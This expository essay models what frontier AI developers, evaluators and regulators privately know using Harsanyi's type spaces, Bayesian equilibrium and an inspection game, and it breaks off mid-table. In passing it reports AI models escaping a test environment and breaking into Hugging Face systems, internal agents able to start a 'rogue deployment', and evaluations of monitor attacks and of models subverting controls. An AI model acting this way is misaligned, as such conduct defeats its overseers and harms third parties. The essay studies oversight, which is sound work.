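# Harsanyi's type spaces as a model of what AI developers and evaluators privately know about capabilities

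## What developers, evaluators and regulators each know that the others do not

Harsanyi's type spaces are a tool of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best decision depends on what others decide. The economist John Harsanyi introduced them in a three-part article in 1967 and 1968 to analyse situations in which the parties know different things, as when a seller knows a used car's faults and the buyer does not. He treated everything that a party privately knows as that party's "type", and assumed that all the types come from a single probability distribution known to everyone. Economists have since applied the method to auctions, insurance and bargaining.

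Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, looks like a natural case for Harsanyi's type spaces. The handful of companies that train these models are called developers here, or laboratories when the subject is their competition with one another. Evaluators are outside bodies, private or governmental, that test the models or inspect the companies' practices. Regulators are the public authorities that set and enforce the rules. Each has private information, which is information that affects the outcome and that the others do not have. Much of it concerns capabilities, meaning what a model can do when people competently prompt, equip and train it for a task. A given test may understate these capabilities.

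### A game in miniature

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much the player values the result, including money, reputation and everything else. For example, two laboratories, A and B, each have a finished model and can either release it now or spend three more months testing it. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

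| | B releases now | B tests longer |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A tests longer | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only its own choice. If B releases now, A gets 2 by releasing and 0 by testing longer. If B tests longer, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by testing longer. A therefore does better by releasing now whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so it also does better by releasing. The only equilibrium is for both to release now and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both tested longer.

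All of that assumed A knows that B has a finished model. Usually A would have to guess. The probability that A gives to the idea before seeing some piece of evidence is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)].

Suppose A's prior that B has a finished model is 30%. B then signs a large contract for computing power to serve customers. A estimates that a laboratory with a finished model would sign such a contract 80% of the time, and a laboratory without one 20% of the time. A's posterior is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

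The change reverses A's decision. If B has nothing to release, suppose A gets 4 from releasing now and 5 from testing longer, since no rival can get in first. If B does have a model, B will release it, as the table showed. When A puts the probability that B has a model at the prior of 30%, it expects 3.4 from releasing and 3.5 from testing, so it tests. At 63%, it expects about 2.7 from releasing and 1.8 from testing, so it releases and skips the three months of testing.

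### What developers know

Real developers face Laboratory A's guessing problem. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better), and Kaplan noted that laboratories rarely share it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released OpenAI's curve two weeks before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), pointed out that the last three points on Anthropic's charts were unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had on sale, so anyone judging the company by its products would have underestimated its capabilities.

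The same article by Kaplan gives an example of a private fact that outsiders have guessed wrong, the training compute of Claude models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and outsiders estimate it from evidence such as a company's chip supply and the industry's long-run trend. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 凤凰网, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far fewer.

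In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the announcement as very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might need less compute than the monitors look for. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only "most" of the year's models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov's reading seems right, so the announcement should lower an outsider's estimate of the compute used for a typical Claude model a good deal, but change the estimate for the best one much less. The number also has legal weight. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so whether the definition covers a model depends on a figure that only the developer knows.

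Developers also keep private benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many public benchmarks into a single capability score, and Anthropic has built its own internal version. An online digest entry titled *Epoch AI* describes that version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the entry, the internal and external data overlap too little for anyone to compare the two sets of scores directly, so an outsider who learns an internal score still has no scale for interpreting it.

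Developers also know how they use their own models internally. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the outside world cannot currently see this, and offers figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its compute goes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer list of disclosures, including the share of compute used to run internal models, how long agents work without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. A developer can look up most of this information, while outsiders have to infer it from hiring, spending and occasional remarks.

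Developers have legitimate reasons for some of their secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some of what it knows could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about compute and training. Charnock and colleagues add that news of a big shift of compute towards internal research could push competitors to speed up their own. Developers also do not know everything about their own models.

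### What evaluators and governments know

Evaluators also have private information. A test becomes much less useful once a developer has trained a model on its questions, so evaluators hold some tasks back, and they have reason to be discreet about exactly how they look for misbehaviour. They also see inside several companies, which lets them make comparisons that a developer could not make from its own records. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and used non-public information on how the four companies deploy them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

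Governments may hold classified information about threats, such as who is trying to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or how close a group is to building a weapon that a model could help with. Outsiders know little about what this information contains, so a developer has to guess at it when deciding how much to spend on protecting a model. Government testers also receive confidential information from developers. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their safeguards.

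### System cards and statutes

The most familiar channel from developer to public is the system card, in which a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model and the safeguards it added. The card normally comes out with the model, so the public learns little from it about models still in internal use. In one exception, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model and reported a large jump in its hacking ability before releasing the model.

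Legislators have begun to place duties on developers. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary of those assessments every quarter. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them fifteen days. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing and overseeing other models, and to have qualified independent evaluators test it. The 2026 text of Illinois' SB 315 goes further on outside checks. *Embedded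 Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, and to explain in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

These rules transfer less information than the list suggests. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a developer must disclose about its internal deployments. A regulator that gets a quarterly summary sees the developer's conclusion but not the evidence for it. If the regulator audits compliance, it learns that a company kept to its own framework, but not how capable the company's newest model is. Confidential reports also give the regulator private information of its own, because reading every developer's summary shows it something about the whole field that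 no single developer knows.

### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded assessments, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues define them, give independent evaluators much the same access as an employee has to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on the company's premises. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have long worked this way. Most earlier testing of frontier models went through an API, a remote connection over which the tester sends prompts and receives answers. A tester working through an API learns almost nothing about how the company itself uses the model.

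In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. The second assessment took place after OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

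For METR's next visit to Anthropic, staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch score, where growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested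 that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic and METR therefore know the full evidence, while everyone else knows the conclusions and that some evidence is missing. Even within METR, not everyone had seen the full evidence. Ajeya Cotra works there but had no part in the project and had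 not seen the unredacted text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from the public version that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report but did not fully share the company's view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public and private wordings also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added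 that exceeding two overall seemed plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the public one would think the range of possibilities was narrower than Anthropic did.

By then the chief executives of both companies had promised to take in evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. On October 15 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can insist on some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company cannot veto what they publish.

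OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organisations, each with a narrower task. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, is sending six people for four months to test whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, a condition Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*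 (2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

The nonprofit laboratory Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff, whom OpenAI must first approve, may study a handful of models, including at least one used only inside the company. They may also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which the models work through a problem. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask OpenAI for more access, and it will report what it requested and what OpenAI granted. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models, so the public will see findings only on released models, while an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;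 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but under these agreements it can't tell either company what it saw at the other. OpenAI knows that Anthropic has a strong unreleased model, and Anthropic knows that OpenAI knows this. Regulators read only summaries of evidence that METR has seen.

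Harsanyi's method would put all this private information into one model. Anthropic's type would include the facts about its November model and its beliefs about what OpenAI has in reserve and what METR will conclude. METR's type would include its unpublished tests and its past experience with OpenAI, and a regulator's type would include its classified briefings. All the players would share one probability distribution over every combination of types, and each player's beliefs would follow from it by Bayes' rule.

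The compute estimates give a first reason to question whether what these players know can be modelled as types drawn from a common prior. If outsiders and developers had all started from one correct prior, the outsiders' guesses should err upwards about as much as downwards in the long run, but for Claude models they leaned one way. The outsiders might have shared one mistake about one company, which a common prior allows, or they and the company might never have had the same prior. Anthropic's figures alone are not enough to tell which.

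## Types and the prior lottery: how Harsanyi's construction works

In the release game between laboratories A and B, A only had to guess whether B had a finished model, because B would release it whatever it thought about A. A small change in the payoffs makes A's problem much harder. Suppose some laboratories, which we call cautious, get 5 instead of 3 when both sides test longer. A cautious laboratory wants to test if its rival tests and release if its rival releases. If p is the probability that the rival tests, a cautious laboratory expects 5p from testing and 2 + 2p from releasing, so it tests only if p is above two thirds. The other laboratories still get 3 and always release. Both A and B have finished models, and each knows its own payoffs but not its rival's.

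If A is cautious, it has to estimate the probability that B is cautious too. But even a cautious B will release if it doubts A, so A also has to estimate what B believes about A. B's doubts depend on what B thinks A believes about B, so A has to estimate that too, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called these estimates first-order, second-order and third-order expectations, and thought the endless regress was the main reason game theorists had made so little progress on games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. The whole sequence is now called a belief hierarchy.

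A's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the payoffs B might have. A's second-order expectation is a probability distribution over the first-order distributions B might hold. The number of expectations grows with the number of players. With four developers, an evaluator and a regulator, each of the six needs 5 first-order expectations and 25 second-order ones. Harsanyi noted that Robert Aumann had shown how to define distributions over distributions properly, but he still found any model built on them extremely cumbersome, so he looked for a way to avoid writing them down.

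### The arms-control setting

The theory developed alongside an attempt to apply game theory to nuclear disarmament. American and Soviet negotiators were meeting in Geneva to discuss mutual cuts, and neither side knew how many weapons the other had. According to the *Foreword* (2015) to the textbook *Repeated Games*, written by a member of the team that worked on the problem, the important number was how many weapons each side would keep, and the other side could not work this out from how many were destroyed.

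The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, whose team included Harsanyi, Aumann, Michael Maschler and Reinhard Selten. Harsanyi had presented a first version of his paper in April 1965 and credited the National Science Foundation and the Ford Foundation with funding it, so the idea probably did not come from the contract. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, describes how the team's reports of 1966 to 1968 drew on Harsanyi's new theory and combined it with the theory of repeated games. In the combined model, two sides play the same game repeatedly, at least one of them does not know which game it is, and each can learn something from the other's moves. In the disarmament problem that Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns studied, a player did not even know its own payoff from a given agreement.

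### What goes into a type

Harsanyi assumed that the players know the general form of each other's payoffs but not all of the numbers in them. For instance, everyone may know that a developer loses revenue with every month of delay, but not how much. The list a_i contains the missing numbers that player i knows and some other players don't, and the list a_0 contains those that nobody knows. Harsanyi similarly assumed that everyone knows the general form of player i's beliefs. The list b_i contains the numbers in those beliefs that other players may not know.

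Together, a_i and b_i form c_i, which Harsanyi called the player's attribute vector or information vector. Each possible value of c_i is a type. A developer's a_i might include its newest model's score on a private hacking benchmark and the cost of a three-month delay. Its b_i might include how likely it thinks a rival is to release first and how good it thinks the evaluator's tests are. A type therefore fixes what *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) calls a player's "tastes and thoughts".

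The list a_0 is removed from the game at this point, because each player averages over the things nobody knows, using its own probabilities, and keeps only the resulting expected payoff. So if nobody, including the developer, knows whether a model can help build a weapon, the developer's type contains an estimate, but the fact itself isn't in the game.

Two functions are left for each player:

- a payoff, V_i(s_1, …, s_n; c_1, …, c_n), which depends on the strategies s that all the players choose and on all their types;
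- a belief, R_i(c^i | c_i), where c^i is the list of everyone else's types. It gives the probabilities that player i assigns to the others' types when its own type is c_i.

Harsanyi got rid of the regress by including each player's beliefs about the other in that player's type. When A assigns probabilities to B's types, A is therefore also assigning probabilities to B's beliefs about A. Those are beliefs about A's types, which include A's beliefs about B. One distribution over types therefore contains the expectations of every order, so nobody has to list them separately.

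Harsanyi set up the model from the standpoint of a single player, whom he called j. V_i and R_i are the functions that j thinks everybody knows. If the evaluator has different functions in mind from the developer, the developer's version of the game can guide the developer's choices but can't reliably predict the evaluator's. The method needs a shared picture of the situation even before the question of shared probabilities arises.

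### From incomplete to imperfect information

A game has incomplete information if some players do not fully know its rules, which here include everyone's payoffs. It has imperfect information if the players know the rules but cannot see everything that has happened so far. Poker has imperfect information because the players know the deck and the odds of every hand but not each other's cards. Game theorists already had methods for games like poker. Harsanyi converted games of incomplete information into games of imperfect information by adding a random deal at the start.

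In the converted game, a chance draw picks the types of all the players at once from a joint distribution R*(c_1, …, c_n). Everyone knows R*, and each player sees only its own type. Harsanyi called R* the basic probability distribution, and economists now call it the common prior. For the new game to stand in for the old one, every type must hold the same beliefs in both:

R_i(c^i | c_i) = R*(c^i | c_i).

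The left side is what player i believes. The right side is what someone who knows R* would believe, by Bayes' rule, after learning that player i's type is c_i.

Harsanyi called the two games Bayes-equivalent if this condition holds for every player and the strategies and payoffs also match. He postulated that a player would choose the same way in both, reasoning that a player who follows Bayesian principles acts on a personal probability of 30% exactly as it would on a known frequency of 30%. The original situation need not have involved a lottery. The analysis can treat Anthropic's November model as a draw from an urn if OpenAI's beliefs about the model match those of someone who knew the urn's contents.

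Harsanyi's example was two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Before they choose, four random events occur. Events e_1 and e_2 determine the costs and financial resources of firms 1 and 2, and f_1 and f_2 determine how much each firm learns about the other. Firm 1 sees only e_1 and f_1, and firm 2 sees only e_2 and f_2, but both know the joint distribution of all four. The same scheme fits two laboratories, A and B, with e_1 as the strength of A's best internal model and f_1 as what A has learned about B. A sees f_1 but has to guess how much B has learned about A.

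Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at the same device for a machine that acts in an environment with a hidden setting. They treat the setting as drawn at random at the start, and the machine has to infer it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, identifies this random draw and Harsanyi's opening chance move as the same construction.

A suitable R* does not always exist. Harsanyi restricted Part I to cases where it does, and waited until Part III to defend the assumption that players' beliefs are consistent in this way. He showed that when R* exists, it is unique in every respect that matters for analysing the game.

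### Treating unknown strategies as unknown payoffs

Harsanyi listed three basic things a player may not know: what physical result a set of choices will produce, how much someone values that result, and which strategies someone has available. The first two amount to ignorance about payoffs, and he used a trick to reduce the third to the same thing.

Harsanyi treats an unavailable strategy as available but gives it a terrible payoff. In the original release game, A did not know whether B had a model to release. Under Harsanyi's approach, B can always release, but a B with no finished model would get something like minus 1,000 from trying. Such a B never releases, so it behaves exactly as if it could not. A's uncertainty about what B can do becomes uncertainty about B's payoffs, which belongs in B's type.

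A modeller can often choose how to describe a player's ignorance. Harsanyi imagined an army that does not know how many firearms its enemy has. If a strategy is "fire half of your guns", the army knows the enemy's strategies but not how much damage each will do. If a strategy is "fire 10,000 guns", the army doesn't know whether the enemy has that strategy. Ignorance about what another player knows can also be described as ignorance about strategies. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a developer has seen the test questions doesn't know whether the developer can follow a plan that depends on them.

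Harsanyi gave each player one long list of strategies, containing everything the player can really do and everything anyone thinks the player might be able to do. He assumed that all the players know the complete list, and wrote that this involved no loss of generality. But it does lose some generality, because it rules out players who have never thought of a strategy on the list. For example, a regulator can attach a probability to a developer being able to make a model hide its abilities only if the regulator has thought of that possibility. Harsanyi's assumption implies that every regulator already has.

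### Three versions of the lottery

Harsanyi described three ways to picture the draw from R*. They give the same probabilities and put the players in the same position, but each is artificial in some way.

In the random-vector model, the players exist from the start, and chance then assigns each one a type. Harsanyi normally meant this version by a "Bayesian game". Oddly, it requires every player to exist, at least briefly, without knowing its own type. A developer would have to exist before it knew anything about its own models or opinions. Harsanyi thought this did little harm as long as one analyses each player's decision after the player has learned its type. It causes trouble if one imagines players committing to a complete plan beforehand.

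The prior-lottery model moves the draw to before the game. Each role has a hypothetical population of possible players that includes every type, and a lottery picks one player from each population. The draws need not be independent, so a certain type of developer may tend to be drawn with a certain type of evaluator. Harsanyi thought this model best represented how real situations arise, but it is not formally a game, because the definition of a game requires the players' identities to be fixed before any chance move.

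In this version, R* represents the probabilities of what Harsanyi called a properly informed observer, an outsider who knows everything that all the players know in common and nothing that is private to any of them. For frontier AI, this would be someone who had studied the public system cards, METR's published reports and the relevant laws, but had never seen a redacted passage. This person would not know Anthropic's type but, on Harsanyi's account, could say how probable each combination of types is. With used cars, the observer could get those probabilities from sales records. But there are only a handful of frontier developers and their models change every few months, so the population from which the lottery draws developers is almost entirely imaginary, and the observer would have to rely largely on judgement.

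Selten suggested the third version, the posterior-lottery model, in which every type is a separate player. If a developer has two possible types and an evaluator has two, the game has four players. All four choose a strategy before a lottery picks one developer and one evaluator whose choices count, and the other two get nothing. A type that R* selects a fifth of the time can expect only a fifth of the payoff it would get in the other versions, but multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number does not change which choice is best for it.

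Selten's version requires many fictitious players, but each has a type and knows it from the start. Harsanyi acknowledged that Selten's game, unlike his own Bayesian game, can be defined even when the players' beliefs are not consistent with any common prior R*.

### A developer and an evaluator

The simplest useful case has one developer and one evaluator with two types each. The developer's new model is either dangerous or safe, and the developer knows which. The evaluator's test is either strong, meaning good at bringing out what a model can do, or weak, and the evaluator knows which. (In reality, either of them may be wrong about its own side.) Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, 60% of tests are strong, and the two facts are independent. R* is then:

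| Independent types | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 12% | 8% |
| Safe model | 48% | 32% |

A developer with a dangerous model looks only at the top row and puts the probability of a strong test at 12 / (12 + 8), or 60%. A developer with a safe model uses the bottom row and gets 48 / (48 + 32), also 60%. Both types of evaluator put the probability of a dangerous model at 20%. When types are independent, a player's own type gives it no information about the other's.

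Independence is not very plausible here because evaluators build tests for the dangers they know about. A model with new and dangerous abilities may therefore be more likely to be given a test that was not designed to detect them. The next table keeps the overall figures of 20% and 60% but assumes that dangerous models and weak tests tend to occur together.

| Correlated types | Strong test | Weak test |
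|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 4% | 16% |
| Safe model | 56% | 24% |

The same arithmetic now gives four different beliefs:

| Player's type | Question | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a dangerous model | Is the test strong? | 60% | 20% |
| Developer with a safe model | Is the test strong? | 60% | 70% |
| Evaluator with a strong test | Is the model dangerous? | 20% | 7% |
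| Evaluator with a weak test | Is the model dangerous? | 20% | 40% |

The developer and evaluator hold these beliefs before the evaluator runs anything. Knowing that its test is weak is itself a reason for the evaluator to worry about the model. A developer with a dangerous model expects to face a weak test, which is encouraging if it wants to get the model past the evaluator.

The table also contains the higher-order expectations that Harsanyi wanted to avoid listing. A developer with a dangerous model sees a 20% chance that it faces a strong-test evaluator, which puts the danger at 7%, and an 80% chance that it faces a weak-test evaluator, which puts it at 40%. On average, it expects the evaluator to put the danger at about 33%. A developer with a safe model expects about 17%. An evaluator with a weak test can then work out what the developer expects it to think, which is 40% of 33 plus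 60% of 17, or about 23%. This is well below the evaluator's actual estimate of 40%, so the evaluator knows that the developer, on average, underestimates how worried it is. If the types were independent, all these estimates would be 20%, at every level.

### Whether every set of beliefs fits

It is easy to derive a belief hierarchy from a table of types. It took longer to settle whether every hierarchy of a developer's beliefs about the facts, about the evaluator's beliefs, and so on can be produced by some type. If not, the method would leave out some possible states of mind, and nobody could tell in advance whether the real ones were among those left out.

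Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, answered this by building the types from the bottom up. They began with a set S of all possible facts about the game. To each element of S they added every possible first-order belief about S for each player, then every possible belief about those combinations, and so on. At each step they kept only coherent beliefs, meaning those that meet two conditions. First, beliefs at different levels must agree wherever they overlap, so an evaluator that puts the probability of danger at 20% must still get 20% when it sums over everything the developer might believe. Second, each player must be certain of its own beliefs.

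They then took the limit of this infinite sequence and proved that it has a simple structure. If T is the set of all possible types and there are n players, then

T = the set of all probability distributions on S × T^(n−1).

A type is a probability distribution over the facts, S, and the other players' types, T. This looks circular because types are defined in terms of types, but such a T provably exists whenever S is compact, a mild technical condition that any finite list of facts or bounded range of test scores meets. Every coherent hierarchy of beliefs corresponds to a type in T. T is called the universal type space because it contains a copy of every smaller type space, such as the two-by-two table, that does not list the same beliefs twice under different names.

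Brandenburger and Dekel's *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (1993) gave a more elementary construction and clarified one requirement. A developer with coherent beliefs might still suspect that the evaluator's beliefs are incoherent. It would then be assigning probability to something that is not a type. The model is closed only if coherence is common knowledge, meaning that all players are coherent, all are certain of this, all are certain that the others are certain, and so on. Heifetz and Samet later proved that a universal type space exists even without the technical conditions on S, although some coherent hierarchies then correspond to no type. This limitation makes no difference for facts as simple as benchmark scores or amounts of compute.

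The universal type space is too large to be practical for calculation. Mertens and Zamir also proved that a type space with finitely many types can approximate any given type space as closely as one likes. This gives some support to models in which a developer has, say, five possible levels of capability. The result does not establish how many types are enough, so it does not justify using only two.

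### Types without a common prior

No step in these constructions uses R*. Each type comes with a belief about the facts and the other players' types, and different players' beliefs need not come from one distribution. Economists still use types this way. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025), for example, defines a type space as just a set of types and a rule that assigns each type a belief about the other player's strategy and type. Battigalli's general definition of a Bayesian game gives each player its own prior. Types could therefore describe what developers and evaluators privately know even if their beliefs don't share a common prior.

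The two-by-two case shows that a common prior can easily fail to exist. Suppose the beliefs are the same as in the correlated table, except that an evaluator with a weak test puts the probability of a dangerous model at 20% instead of 40%. We can try to recover R* by comparing two of its cells, "dangerous model, weak test" and "safe model, strong test", in two ways.

1. A developer with a dangerous model thinks a weak test 4 times as likely as a strong one. An evaluator with a strong test thinks a safe model 14 times as likely as a dangerous one. So the first cell should be 4/14 of the second, or about 0.29.
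2. An evaluator with a weak test thinks a dangerous model a quarter as likely as a safe one. A developer with a safe model thinks a weak test 3/7 as likely as a strong one. So the first cell should be 3/28 of the second, or about 0.11.

No single table can satisfy both. With the original 40%, the second route also gives 0.29, and R* exists. Mertens and Zamir used a case like this to show that a common prior generally does not exist when each type's beliefs can be anything. If there is a common prior, any three of the four beliefs determine the fourth, and two organisations that form their opinions separately would arrive at that value only by luck or because of something in how they reason. The types are still well defined without a common prior. A developer with a dangerous model can still work out that it expects the evaluator to put the danger at about 17%, and the rest of the hierarchy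 follows as before.

Mertens and Zamir proved that, in a finite type space, each player can work out from its own beliefs whether there is a common prior and what it is. The player goes through the types it considers possible, and the types those types consider possible, and checks whether one distribution fits them all. If one does, it is unique, and the players will normally all find the same one.

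"Normally" hides an awkward exception, which comes from one of their examples, here with a developer and an evaluator as the players. Suppose a developer with a dangerous model is certain that the test is strong, and an evaluator with a weak test is certain that the model is safe. Let the other two types have beliefs that fit this common prior:

| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 1/2 | 0 |
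| Safe model | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Now suppose that the model is dangerous and the test is weak. The developer and the evaluator each do their own calculation and find this table. Each concludes that they share a common prior that allows the true situation, but both are wrong, because the prior gives the true situation a probability of zero. Mertens and Zamir excluded such cases by assuming that no player rules out the true situation. Given that assumption, they proved that whether the players' beliefs come from a common prior is common knowledge among them.

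## Bayesian Nash equilibrium, worked through for a developer and an evaluator

A type space describes what the players know and believe, but not what they will do. For that, Harsanyi extended Nash equilibrium to players with types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player has a plan with one action for every type it might be, and no type of any player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own action while the others keep to their plans. In Harsanyi's notation, the action that type c_i of player i takes must be the s_i that maximises

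Σ R*(c^i | c_i) × V_i(s_i, s^i*; c_i, c^i).

The sum runs over every combination c^i of the other players' types, and s^i* lists the actions those types take under their plans. Each combination is weighted by the probability that type c_i assigns to it.

The release game between cautious laboratories shows how this replaces the endless guessing. Suppose that 80% of laboratories are cautious, that both laboratories know this, and that types are independent. Consider the plan "test longer if cautious, otherwise release". If B follows it, A expects B to test with probability 80%, which is above two thirds, so a cautious A tests too. The same goes for B, so the plan is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both laboratories to release regardless of type, because a cautious laboratory that expects its rival to release does better by releasing too. The definition doesn't determine which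 equilibrium the laboratories will reach.

Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* shows that every Nash equilibrium of the converted game, which opens with a lottery, gives a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information* adds a small qualification about types with zero probability. Such a type has no effect on a player's average payoff, so it can take any action in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but a Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires it to choose its best action.

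When all players know each other's payoffs, ordinary Nash equilibrium is enough, even if they cannot see each other's moves. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether an AI company has properly removed certain data from a model. The audits are unannounced, so neither side sees the other's move. But the paper assumes that the auditor knows the relevant facts about the model, for instance from registries under the EU's AI Act, so neither side has a hidden type. With hidden types, a player must also consider types other than its own. For example, a developer with a safe model must consider what developers with dangerous models would do, because the evaluator cannot tell them apart and responds to both in the same way.

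### An inspection game

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as one in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping to a legal obligation that it may want to break. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to the disarmament problems of the 1960s, from which it spread to many other fields. The version below most resembles the tax auditing model in *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor* (Reinganum and Wilde), where a fixed share of taxpayers always comply and the rest act strategically. Developers with safe models take the place of the honest taxpayers here, though they tell the truth only because they have nothing to hide.

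A new model is dangerous with probability 30%, and only the developer knows whether it is. If the model is safe, the developer always says so. If it is dangerous, the developer can report the danger or falsely claim that the model is safe. The evaluator is strong or weak with probability 50% each, independently of the model, and only the evaluator knows which. After a safety claim, the evaluator can accept it or inspect the model. An inspection exposes a false claim with probability 90% if the evaluator is strong and 30% if it is weak. Inspecting lowers the evaluator's payoff by 1, and exposing a false claim raises it by 10.

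| What happens with a dangerous model | Developer gets | Evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports the danger | 0 | 0 |
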